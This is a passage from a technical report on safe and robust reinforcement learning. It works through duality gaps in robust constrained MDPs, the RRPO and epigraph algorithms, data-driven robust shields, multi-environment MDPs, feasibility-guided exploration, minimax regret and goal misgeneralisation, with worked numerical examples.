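Uncertain dynamics remove both advantages, because benefit and harm may have different worst cases. For a delivery robot, heavy traffic may be worst for punctuality, while fast, empty roads may be worst for collisions. The Lagrangian then combines the benefit from one environment with the harm from another, so it is not the return of any single MDP, and dynamic programming no longer applies. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that Slater's condition no longer guarantees a zero duality gap either.

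### A two-state example with a duality gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with a positive gap. It has two states, which we can think of as working and undergoing a safety check. The system starts at work and can either continue working or request a check. A request fails with probability p, in which case the system stays at work. Otherwise, the system spends the next step in a check and then returns to work. Each step at work adds 1 to the benefit, and each step in a check adds 1 to the amount of checking, which must reach a required minimum. This minimum is a harm limit with the sign reversed. The discount factor is 0.5, and p may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

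Let x be the probability that the policy requests a check when at work, so that a check follows with probability q = x(1 − p). The discounted benefit V₀ satisfies

V₀ = 1 + 0.5(1 − q)V₀ + 0.25qV₀, so V₀ = 4/(2 + q).

Every step counts as either work or checking, and one unit per step adds up to 2 after discounting, so the discounted amount of checking is 2 − V₀ = 2q/(2 + q). If p were known, benefit and checking would therefore trade off along a straight line.

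With p uncertain, the benefit is lowest when requests succeed often. Setting p = 0.25 gives V₀ = 16/(8 + 3x). Checking is lowest when requests succeed rarely, and setting p = 0.75 gives a worst-case amount v = 2x/(8 + x). Eliminating x gives the trade-off between the two worst cases:

V₀ = (2 − v)/(1 + v).

The largest possible v is 2/9, reached when the policy always requests a check. Ma and colleagues set the required minimum at 1, which no policy can reach, but their argument works for any minimum strictly between 0 and 2/9. The table uses a minimum of 1/9, or about 0.111.

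| Policy | Worst-case benefit | Worst-case checking |
|---|---|---|
| Never request a check (x = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Request with probability 8/17 | 1.7 | 0.111 |
| Request with probability 1/2 | 1.684 | 0.118 |
| Always request a check (x = 1) | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Toss a coin once, then always or never request | 1.727 | 0.111 |

If the policy must be a single value of x, the best choice is 8/17, with a benefit of 1.7. Maximising the Lagrangian never gives this value. The trade-off curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so for any multiplier, one of the endpoints scores at least as well as every point between them. Never requesting a check scores highest when the multiplier is below 27/11 (about 2.45), and always requesting one scores highest when it is above. At 27/11, both score 19/11 (about 1.727), while x = 8/17 scores only 1.7. The duality gap is 19/11 − 1.7, or about 0.027,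 even though Slater's condition holds. The condition holds because always requesting a check gives twice the required amount.

This small gap has a large effect on the policy. A developer who deploys whichever policy is best at the final Lagrange multiplier gets either no checks at all or an unnecessary 14% loss of benefit. Ma and colleagues add that some Lagrangian algorithms can still find a good policy when the gap is positive. For instance, averaging the two extreme policies gives x = 1/2, which satisfies the constraint and loses only 1% of the benefit.

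In the last row of the table, the developer closes the gap by tossing a coin once, before the system starts, and running one of the two extreme policies throughout. The benefit is the average of 2 and 16/11, which is 19/11, and the amount of checking is the average of 0 and 2/9, which is 1/9. By changing the odds, the developer can reach any point on the straight line between the two policies. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the gap is always zero if the developer may randomise in this way, but they treat this as a different problem from the usual one, in which the policy randomises at each step.

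The difference matters for safety because, after the coin toss, half of all deployments run a policy that never requests a check, and anyone who sees the result knows which ones. A company with 100 sites could meet a requirement on total checking by running each policy at 50 of them, but it would fail a requirement that applied to each site.

Training can also fail when the constraint has the right weight relative to the objective. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, construct a problem with two environments in which improving the objective and improving the constraint value require opposite changes to the policy. At one poor policy the two gradients cancel, and a slight change to the problem makes that policy a local optimum. Gradient descent stops there although a much better policy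 exists.

### RRPO

Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does without a price. It treats the benefit as one more constraint, with a required minimum d₀ that rises as training goes on. This is the same device as the number t that moved an uncertain objective into the constraints at the start of the report. Each round has these steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's worst-case value for the benefit and for each constraint.
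2. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance δ, change the policy to improve that constraint.
3. If the constraints hold but the benefit is more than δ below d₀, change the policy to improve the benefit.
4. If nothing falls short, save the policy and set d₀ to its benefit.

The algorithm returns the best policy it has saved. The published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in step 4, so the next round would be identical. An implementation presumably also updates the policy there to improve the benefit, as the earlier, non-robust algorithm CRPO does. To improve a quantity, RRPO multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ/(1 − γ)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Q is the worst-case value of taking that action now and following the current policy afterwards, and η is the step size.

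After T rounds, the benefit is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best that a feasible policy can achieve. The constraints may be violated by up to δ, which is also O(1/√T) + O(c). Here c is the width of the uncertainty set, defined as the most that the probability of an event, given the same state and action, can differ between two environments in the set. In the two-state example, c is 0.5. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy will meet the harm limit, however long training lasts. The designer can compensate by training with a limit that is stricter by δ, but if the uncertainty set is wide, that limit may be impossible to meet.

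The term in c was missing from the first version of the paper and was added after public discussion during review exposed an error in the proof. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state, including the harmful ones, with at least some minimum frequency, even under its worst transitions. Ma and colleagues suggest starting each run in a random state, which is reasonable in a simulator but not with a real system that can do damage.

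The researchers tested RRPO on a 4 by 6 grid with two routes to a target. The short route passes close to dangerous squares, and the long one avoids them. The agent incurs 1 unit of harm each time it hits a dangerous square or the edge of the grid, and the limit on discounted harm is 0.2. Moves always succeed in training, but the agent sometimes slips in the test environment. CRPO learned the short route, which risks breaking the limit when the agent slips, while RRPO learned the long one. In a second test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. When the researchers increased gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less harm than CRPO.

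These tests mainly show the benefit of planning for the worst case, since CRPO does not. A third experiment, with a simulated running robot and an energy limit, is more relevant to the choice between RRPO and a penalty for breaking the constraint. RRPO stayed within the limit and outperformed a robust Lagrangian method, which uses such a penalty. A robust method with no constraint scored highest but used too much energy.

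### The epigraph method

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues also turn the objective into a constraint, but they search for the best attainable value directly. For each guess at the benefit, their algorithm looks for the policy that minimises the largest shortfall across the benefit target and all the constraints. If that shortfall is zero or less, the guess is attainable and the next one is higher. Otherwise the next guess is lower. In the two-state example, starting from a range of 0 to 2, the guesses 1 and 1.5 are attainable and 1.75 is not, and the search approaches 1.7. Each guess halves the range, so if returns lie between 0 and 10, about 11 guesses are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

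The hard part is finding the policy with the smallest shortfall for each guess. In their 2024 paper, Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that gradient descent always finds it, and therefore that the whole method finds a policy within ε of optimal after roughly ε⁻⁴ worst-case evaluations. They have since withdrawn both claims in an erratum, because the proof relied on an identity that is false in general.

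The 2026 paper gives an example in which gradient descent fails. It has two ordinary states, a costly third state, and two possible environments. In each environment, one of the ordinary states is dangerous because choosing action 2 there leads to the costly state. Choosing action 1 in the other ordinary state leads to the dangerous one. A policy that always chooses action 1 never moves into the costly state, and its worst-case cost of 0.1 comes only from runs that start there. Always choosing action 2 gives a cost of 0.505. A policy that chooses action 2 most of the time and action 1 occasionally does worse than either, because it enters the dangerous state more often and then usually chooses action 2 there. Gradient descent that starts from always choosing action 2 therefore stays near that policy.

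Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even when the transitions are (s,a)-rectangular, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. Deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is also NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having to satisfy several constraints with one policy. With only one constraint on harm, the designer can use the robust Bellman update to find the lowest attainable worst-case harm and compare it with the limit.

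Ma and colleagues compared RRPO favourably with the epigraph method because it needed about ε⁻² rounds rather than ε⁻⁴ evaluations. For an accuracy of 0.01, that is 10,000 against 100 million, ignoring constants. This comparison is now out of date. The epigraph figure has no valid proof, and RRPO reaches the stated accuracy only up to the error of order c, which the hardness result suggests no fast method can remove in general. In one standard setting, each RRPO round also needs about ε⁻² samples to estimate the worst case, which brings the total to 100 million samples.

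In experiments on randomly generated problems with five constraints, the epigraph method still quickly found low-cost policies that satisfied the constraints, while the Lagrangian methods failed to find any feasible policy in some settings. A developer can use either method to propose a policy, then check with a separate worst-case evaluation that it meets the limits. This evaluation is efficient for rectangular sets, and it is valid even though the search lacks a guarantee. Without that guarantee, the search may return a worse policy or fail to find a feasible one.

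### Robust shielding

RRPO and the epigraph method must be given an uncertainty set, and both may try harmful policies during training. A *shield* is a mechanism that stops a learning agent from choosing unsafe actions, both during and after training. Earlier shields generally required the designer to know the transition probabilities relevant to safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from data instead.

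They replace the limit on average discounted harm with a limit on the probability of ever breaking a safety rule, such as "never enter this area". This probability must be at most, say, 5% under the worst transitions in the uncertainty set. This is a chance constraint within each environment and a robust constraint across environments. Violations aren't discounted, so one after 500 steps counts as much as one now. Only the safety requirement is robust. The agent learns to maximise its reward in the actual environment, so the benefit and the harm no longer have conflicting worst cases.

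The method first samples each state-action pair many times in a simulator and counts where it leads. From the counts, it calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability. At 99.9% confidence, a crash that never happens in 10 samples could still have a probability as high as 53%. After 1,000 samples without a crash, the upper bound is 0.76%, and after 20,000 it is 0.04%. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and contains all the transition probabilities within these intervals. Because the chances of error add up across intervals, a set built from 50 transitions at 99.9% confidence each contains the true environment with at least 95% confidence.

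The method then calculates, for each state, a bound β on the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible under the worst-case dynamics. States that already break the rule have β = 1. For every other state, the robust Bellman update calculates each action's worst-case average of β over the next states and sets β to the lowest of these averages. If β at the starting state is above the permitted 5%, the method cannot build a shield.

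While the agent runs, the shield keeps a budget, initially 5%, for the remaining probability of violation. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might come next, and each budget must be at least that state's β. The shield permits the choice only if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no more than the current budget.

Suppose an action leads to state A, where β is 0, or to state B, where β is 20%, and the probability of B is between 0.1 and 0.2. The worst-case average is at least 0.2 × 20% = 4%, which is within the agent's 5% budget, so the shield permits the action and the agent can carry a budget of up to 1.25% into A. If the probability of B could be as high as 0.4, the average would be 8%, and the shield would not let the agent choose the action with certainty. It would let the agent choose it with probability 0.625 and otherwise take an action that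 carries no risk, since 0.625 × 8% = 5%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits satisfies the safety requirement in every environment in the uncertainty set, and therefore in the true environment if the set contains it. They also prove that, under further conditions, the best permitted policy achieves nearly as much reward as the best safe policy, and that the gap shrinks as more data narrows the intervals.

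The safety guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designer must describe the safety-relevant part of the world with finitely many states and label the unsafe ones correctly. The simulator must have the same transition probabilities as the real environment, since the intervals account only for sampling error. Sampling can't prove that a transition never happens, so the researchers assume either that the designer already knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. The second assumption is hard to accept for catastrophes, because it excludes any rarer than the minimum.

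The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever the researchers could build them. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned higher rewards, but frequently failed the requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. With too little data, the robust method could not produce a shield in some tasks, including a version of Pacman with slippery movement. With more data, its rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities. The main evidence for the robust shields' safety is the proof, because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a low violation rate.

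The amount of data needed limits where the method applies. With 1,000 safety-relevant states and ten actions, sampling each state-action pair 20,000 times takes 200 million simulated transitions. That is feasible with a fast simulator of a robot or a game. For an AI agent that works through text and software tools, the designer would first have to reduce the situations it can face to a manageable number of states, and the guarantee would hold only if those states kept everything relevant to safety.

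## One policy for a finite list of environments

Rectangular uncertainty sets include combinations of dynamics that no real environment has. Sometimes a designer can list the possible environments instead. The delivery robot's tyres might have one of three levels of grip, the same everywhere, or the robot might be bound for one of four buildings with known floor plans. A *multiple-environment MDP* models this with one set of states, one set of actions and a finite list of transition functions, one for each environment. The environment is fixed from the start, and the policy observes the current state but not which environment it is in.

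The model dates from 2014. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment guideline for two groups of patients who respond differently to the same drugs, when doctors cannot tell in advance who belongs to which group. The guideline has to work for both groups, but it can adjust the treatment based on how the patient responds. Methods that treat the uncertainty at each step as independent cannot learn from the past in this way, so Raskin and Sankur consider the guarantees of such methods too pessimistic.

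Let p(π, e) be the probability that policy π succeeds in environment e, where success might mean reaching a goal or never entering a harmful state. There are two ways to combine these probabilities into a single score:

- The *universal value* is the highest success probability that one policy can guarantee in every environment, or the maximum over π of the minimum over e of p(π, e).
- The *prior value* is the highest average success probability under a stated belief b about which environment applies, or the maximum over π of Σ b(e) p(π, e).

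(Strictly, each maximum is a supremum, because policies may approach the best value without reaching it.)

*An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) gives a minimal example of the difference between the universal and prior requirements. Action a succeeds only in the first environment, and action b only in the second. If the environments are equally likely, always choosing a and tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b both succeed half the time on average. In the worst case, always choosing a fails every time, while the coin still succeeds half the time. The universal requirement can therefore make randomising necessary, which the prior requirement never does. The coin's guarantee also depends on secrecy, because an attacker who sees the result before choosing the environment can make the policy fail every time.

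### Finding out which environment applies

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses a card game to show what a policy can gain from observation. A deck contains two types of card. Two thirds of the cards are type 1 in environment E1, and two thirds are type 2 in E2. The player can draw cards, returning each one to the deck, and then has to guess which type is more common.

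Without any draws, a coin toss gives the best guarantee, and it is wrong half the time. After one draw, guessing the type drawn is wrong with probability 1/3 in either environment. After three draws, guessing the majority type is wrong if at least two draws show the rarer type, which has probability 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or 0.259. With five draws, the error probability falls to 0.210.

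Suppose the requirement is an error of at most 25% in both environments. No policy can meet it with fewer than five draws, since a fourth draw does not improve on three. Five draws make the requirement feasible, even though the list of environments has not changed. More draws can bring the error as low as the designer likes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 83 draws are enough for an error below 1%, and 249 are enough for an error below one in a million. But the policy has to remember what it has drawn. A policy that uses only the latest card cannot get below an error of 1/3, however many cards it draws.

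Drawing cards is harmless, but an AI agent's experiments may not be. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, which counts as a failure and ends the game.

| Draws before guessing | Failure probability, harmless draws | Failure probability, dangerous draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.533 |

When draws are dangerous, the best policy draws once and fails with probability 40%. A policy that decides after each card whether to draw another cannot do better, because from the second draw on, each draw adds more risk than its information removes. No policy can now meet the 25% limit.

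A requirement of no harm at all restricts experiments even more. Raskin and Sankur point out that a policy stays safe with probability one only if every run it could produce stays safe. The policy therefore cannot take an action that might do harm in some environment until it has ruled that environment out completely. Statistical evidence is never enough, because even after 249 draws that strongly favour E1, the deck could still be E2. To rule out E2, the policy needs an observation that cannot occur in E2.

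*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these two kinds of evidence with a 52-card deck. If one card has been removed, the player can keep sampling until all 51 others have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then name the missing card with certainty. If a duplicate of one card has been added, the player can only guess the card that has appeared most often. The probability of being right approaches one as the sampling continues, but never reaches it.

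Observation can also mislead a policy if the true environment is missing from the list. Suppose type 1 makes up two thirds of the deck, but for some unforeseen reason the safe guess is type 2. A player who guesses the type of a single drawn card is wrong 67% of the time, and one who guesses the majority type of five cards is wrong 79% of the time. The policy becomes more confident as it draws, because it treats every card as evidence for one of the two listed environments.

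### When averaging can replace the worst case

It is usually simpler to train a policy for average performance over a list of environments than for the worst of them. In multi-task reinforcement learning, where one policy learns several tasks, the standard objective is a plain average over the tasks, according to *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026). With 1,000 tasks, a policy could fail completely at one of them and still average 99.9%. (These policies usually know which task they face, so they don't have to find out.)

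Bordais and Raskin prove that averaging over environments is enough when success has to be certain. If every environment has positive weight, a policy succeeds with probability one on average exactly when it does so in each environment. Likewise, policies can bring the average success probability arbitrarily close to one if and only if they can do so in all environments at once. This is because an environment with weight w, where the policy fails with probability f, contributes wf to the average failure rate, so f is at most the average failure rate divided by w.

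The exact weights therefore matter a great deal unless the policy is perfect. With the autonomy example's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an average failure rate of 0.1% guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% in the severe environment. For an environment with a weight of one in a million, the same guarantee needs an average failure rate of one in a hundred million. (In an infinite list, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so no positive average failure rate gives a guarantee for every environment.) A developer who averages can compensate by giving rare but dangerous environments weights much higher than their probabilities.

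When certainty is impossible, the policy with the best average can be useless in one of the environments. Bordais and Raskin consider a player who initially assigns probabilities of 1/4 to E1 and 3/4 to E2. If the first card is type 2, the probability of E2 rises to 6/7. If the card is type 1, it falls only to 3/5, so type 2 is still the better guess. A player who gets one draw and wants the best average should therefore guess type 2 whichever card is drawn.

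| Policy with one draw | Success in E1 | Success in E2 | Average with weights 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess type 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Guess the type drawn | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The prior value depends on the weights. If E1 has weight w, always guessing type 1 averages w, always guessing type 2 averages 1 − w, and guessing the type drawn averages 2/3. The prior value is the largest of these three numbers. It is lowest when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, where it equals the universal value, 2/3.

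That is an instance of a general theorem by Bordais and Raskin that the universal value equals the lowest prior value over all possible beliefs. Half of the proof is immediate, because a policy that succeeds with probability at least v in every environment also averages at least v under any weights. The other half uses von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory, which applies because the list is finite.

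A single set of environment weights can prove that a requirement is impossible. In the game with dangerous draws, no policy averages more than 60% success when the environments have equal weight, so no policy can guarantee more than 60% in both. A developer whose best policy falls short of a safety target can use this kind of calculation to decide whether to keep training or change the requirement.

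The theorem also means that averaging gives the right value if the developer finds the least favourable weights, but it may not give the right policy. In Raskin's two-action example, the least favourable weights are equal and every policy then averages one half, so training on that average could produce the policy that always chooses a, which never succeeds in the second environment. Small errors in the weights can be just as serious. Bordais and Raskin show that moving 1% of the weight from one environment to another changes the prior value by at most 0.01. But in the card game, if w drops from just above 1/3 to just below it, the best policy switches from guessing the type drawn to always guessing type 2, and success in E1 falls from 2/3 to zero.

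The developer may have to mix several policies to get the best worst-case performance. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show that, for tasks of fixed length with n environments, there is an optimal worst-case policy that mixes at most n deterministic ones. These can all come from any class that is sufficient for maximising weighted averages over the environments. The system picks one at random before it starts and follows it throughout. A policy here can toss a coin at the first step and remember the result, so mixing needs no separate assumption, unlike in the two-state example of work and safety checks. As in that example, though, the guarantee is an average over the random choice and may not hold for the policy the system picks.

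### What it costs to find the policy

When a policy must be certain to succeed, an algorithm can keep track of which environments are still possible. It replaces each state s with pairs (s, K), where K is the set of environments consistent with everything observed so far. If an observation is impossible in some environment, the algorithm permanently removes that environment from K. This becomes difficult as the number of possible sets grows, since ten environments have 1,023 non-empty subsets and 50 have about 10¹⁵.

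Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, showed that the algorithm does not have to store all these sets at once. They proved that deciding whether one policy can reach a target with probability one in every environment is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in its size, though possibly in exponential time, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable with polynomial memory. Computer scientists do not expect such problems to have polynomial-time algorithms. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether success can be made arbitrarily close to certain is also PSPACE-complete.

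Both problems take only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. With three or four environments, the number of states can therefore be large, but computing time grows quickly as environments are added. Raskin and Sankur proved that finding a policy that meets a threshold such as "at least 75% success in each environment" is NP-hard, even with two environments and no loops in the dynamics. Relaxing a safety requirement from 100% to 99% may thus make a suitable policy harder to compute, even if more policies qualify.

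According to Raskin, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can always calculate the universal value exactly. Algorithms can approximate it to any accuracy. Chatterjee and colleagues gave one whose memory use is doubly exponential, and Bordais and Raskin reduced this to exponential, or to polynomial if the transition probabilities are written in unary, which takes a lot of space for very small or finely graded probabilities. Bordais and Raskin's method updates the belief about the environment by Bayes' rule after each informative observation. With enough observations, the probability of some environment almost always becomes tiny, and the algorithm drops it, which introduces an error no larger than that probability. Eventually one environment is left, which is an ordinary MDP. To find the universal value, the algorithm repeats the calculation for a fine grid of initial beliefs and takes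 the lowest result.

The method works because the hidden environment never changes, so what the policy learns about it stays true. In a general *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the policy receives only partial information about a state that keeps changing. For POMDPs with no time limit and no discounting, the corresponding approximation problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

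### How much the policy has to remember

Van der Vegt and colleagues also constructed a family of problems in which the policy needs a very large memory. Problem n has 2n environments, arranged in n pairs. The policy first makes n observations, one for each pair. The observation is always A in the pair's first environment, always B in its second, and A or B with equal probability in the other environments. Each observation therefore rules out one member of its pair. The policy then gets n guesses at the environment, and one of them must be right.

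After the observations, n environments are left, one from each pair, so the policy is certain to succeed if it guesses each in turn. But there are 2ⁿ possible sets of survivors, and the policy's memory has to distinguish all of them. If two different sets led to the same memory state, the policy would have to cover more than n environments with n guesses. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, which is over a million for 40 environments (n = 20).

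The memory this requires is small, because 20 bits can represent a million memory states. The policy can store one letter per pair and follow a simple rule: if the letter is A, guess the first member of the pair, and otherwise guess the second. The exponential growth is a problem for methods that write the policy out as a table with a row for every memory state. For a system that logs its observations, the difficulty is finding the right rule. Restricting the search to policies without memory would not make it easy, since deciding whether a successful one exists is NP-complete. In practice, van der Vegt and colleagues' program, which explores only part of the space of states and environment sets, was faster than an existing method for general POMDPs on almost all their benchmarks.

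### When the state is hidden too

An AI agent usually does not know the full state of the world or which environment it is in. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, finding the best worst-case policy is PSPACE-complete. The problem is still PSPACE-complete for a POMDP with a single environment, so a list of environments does not put it in a harder complexity class. The paper also gave a practical algorithm that was much faster than the only earlier one.

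Bovy and colleagues show, however, that a list makes the problem harder in many special cases. A single fully observed MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the dynamics are known and the environments differ only in which label the policy sees in each state. A robot might know how a building is laid out, for example, but not which sensor code stands for which room. Other cases get no harder. If the policy observes nothing, or if the dynamics and observations are both deterministic, the problem is NP-complete with one environment and stays so with many. It is also in NP if the environments differ only in the probability that the policy sees the true state, provided that this probability is above zero and the same in every state. The environment with the lowest probability is then the worst, so the designer can ignore the others.

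Limiting the policy's memory can make planning harder. Bovy and colleagues studied policies that act only on the current time and the latest observation. Finding the best such policy is NP-complete for a single POMDP. With several environments, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem whose complexity class lies between NP and PSPACE. The polynomials arise because the policy cannot remember an initial coin toss, so it has to randomise separately at each step, and the probabilities at different steps multiply.

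If the policy observes nothing, the problem drops back to NP-complete once the policy has at least as many memory states as there are environments, because it can then remember which of the n action sequences it drew at the start. With only 99% as many memory states as environments, the general problem stays in the harder class. A policy that receives observations may also need memory for them, and Bovy and colleagues leave open how much would be enough to make planning easier.

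## When some environments cannot be made safe

Suppose a designer lists three environments and scores each policy 1 where it succeeds and 0 where it fails. Every policy scores 0 in the third environment.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Lowest score | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

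Policy A is better than B because it scores the same in two environments and higher in the third. But maximin ranks policies by their lowest score, so it ties A with both B and a policy that fails everywhere. Similarly, a harm limit that no policy can meet, like the one in the first section, rejects good and bad policies alike.

Regret separates the two policies because it compares each score with the best attainable one. Another fix is to keep maximin and compare the second-lowest scores when the lowest ones tie. This also favours A, but it is fragile. If B scored 0.01 in both the second and third environments while A's scores stayed the same, this rule would choose B, although A does far better in the second environment.

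Some environments are hopeless from the start, and others become hopeless because of what the system has already done. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use emergency braking to show that a violation can become unavoidable well before it happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 50 metres away. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. On ice, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres, so a crash is already unavoidable. The icy road was not yet hopeless when the obstacle was more than 100 metres away, because the car could still have stopped in time.

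A problem can also look infeasible when it isn't. Yang and colleagues give two causes, poor training and badly designed constraints. In their braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps reached states where a violation was unavoidable, while one trained for 10,000 steps largely avoided such states. A planner that looked too few steps ahead also braked too late. Sometimes the constraint itself is wrong, and *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) warns that learning constraints from data may make infeasible ones more likely.

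### Searching for the largest safe set

So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, describe what a hopeless environment does to training. If an adversary may choose the weather and the initial speed for a self-driving car, it can choose a snowstorm and a speed at which every policy crashes. Training on that case teaches the policy nothing about driving in rain. They therefore look for the largest set of environments in which a policy can stay safe:

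maximise the size of U′, a subset of U, subject to some policy never entering an unsafe state in any environment in U′.

In their formulation, the policy observes which environment it is in, so it can behave differently in each. The largest safe set then contains every environment where safety is possible. If the policy could not tell the environments apart, it might be able to be safe in either of two environments but not in both. In the card game without draws, for instance, a player who must never be wrong can be safe in E1 or E2 but not both, so someone would have to choose which to give up.

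Nobody knows the largest safe set in advance. The dynamics are deterministic, so the actions from a safe run would work again in the same environment. One safe run therefore proves that safety is possible there for the length of the run, which is 1,000 steps in most of the tasks. An unsafe run may only mean that the policy has not learned enough yet. If the dynamics were random, even a safe run would prove little, since it might have been luck.

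Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in a mixture of environments.
2. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Add every environment that had a safe run to a permanent record.
4. Train a classifier to predict which environments a policy can make safe. Half of its examples come from the record and always count as safe. The other half come from the latest runs, with their actual outcomes.
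5. Find the environment in the record where the current policy seems most likely to fail, and add it to a rehearsal list.

In step 1, 88% of environments come from those the classifier marks as unsafe, 10% from the rehearsal list and 2% from the original distribution. Exploration breaks a cycle in which a weak policy fails in most environments, the record stays small, and training never reaches the harder cases. Rehearsal keeps the policy from forgetting what it has learned.

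The record matters most when the policy gets worse in some environments. Suppose an environment is equally common in both halves of the classifier's data, and the current policy always fails there. Half of its examples still count as safe, so an ideal classifier gives it 0.5, just enough for a safe label. An environment that no policy can make safe never has a safe example, so it gets 0, as does a difficult environment that FGE hasn't solved yet. The unsafe label therefore means only "not yet solved", and FGE trains more on environments with that label, including those that no policy can make safe.

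### Results on simulated robots

So and colleagues tested FGE on several control tasks, two of them with robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must not fall through the gap between two floating platforms, and its starting position along them varies between environments. In Cheetah, a robot on a moving platform must keep its head between two boundaries, which requires standing on its hind legs when the platform drops far enough. The force on the platform varies between environments.

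The researchers compared FGE with eight earlier methods, using the same learning algorithm and varying only the choice of training environments. The simplest method, *domain randomisation*, draws them at random from a fixed distribution. The researchers measured progress on hard cases using the environments that domain randomisation never made safe but at least one other method did. On the MuJoCo tasks, FGE covered over 50% more of these than the best earlier method. In Hopper, it quickly solved the flat ground and eventually spent a third of its samples on the gap, where the robot learned a recovery manoeuvre. In a driving task, removing exploration greatly reduced coverage, and removing rehearsal made the policy fail in more of the environments that domain randomisation could handle.

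These figures leave out any environment that every method failed to solve, so even 100% coverage would not show that FGE had found the whole safe set. An idealised version of the method has a convergence proof, but the proof assumes convexity and an exact search for the worst case, and neither holds with neural networks. FGE also isn't designed to limit the damage where it fails. A run ends with the same penalty whether the car brushes a barrier or hits it at full speed.

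### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues applied the rule to training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), where one program, the adversary, designs mazes for an agent to solve. An adversary trained to minimise the agent's reward tends to put the goal where the agent cannot reach it. An adversary trained to maximise regret gains nothing from such a maze, because the agent's reward and the best attainable reward are both zero. It does better with mazes that are hard but solvable.

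Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, if three conditions hold. Such a policy must exist, every outcome must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either class.

The last condition matters for safety. Suppose a careful policy scores 0.5 in both of two environments, while a fast one scores 1 in the first but causes an accident in the second and scores 0.2. The careful policy's worst regret is 0.5 and the fast policy's is 0.3, so if the designer has to pick one of the two, minimax regret selects the fast policy despite the accident. If the accident scored −1 instead, the fast policy's worst regret would be 1.5 and minimax regret would select the careful policy. The designer therefore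 has to make the penalty for an accident much larger than any difference in usefulness.

### Proxy goals

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a trained policy stays competent in a new environment but uses that competence to pursue a proxy goal instead of the intended one. A *proxy goal* leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training, but to very different behaviour in some new environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

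One theorem covers training for the best average return, and another covers training for minimax regret. Returns lie between 0 and 1. In a share α of training environments and a share β of deployment environments, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C on the true goal. In all the others, pursuing the proxy loses nothing on the true goal. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so both theorems cover every policy within a tolerance ε of the optimum.

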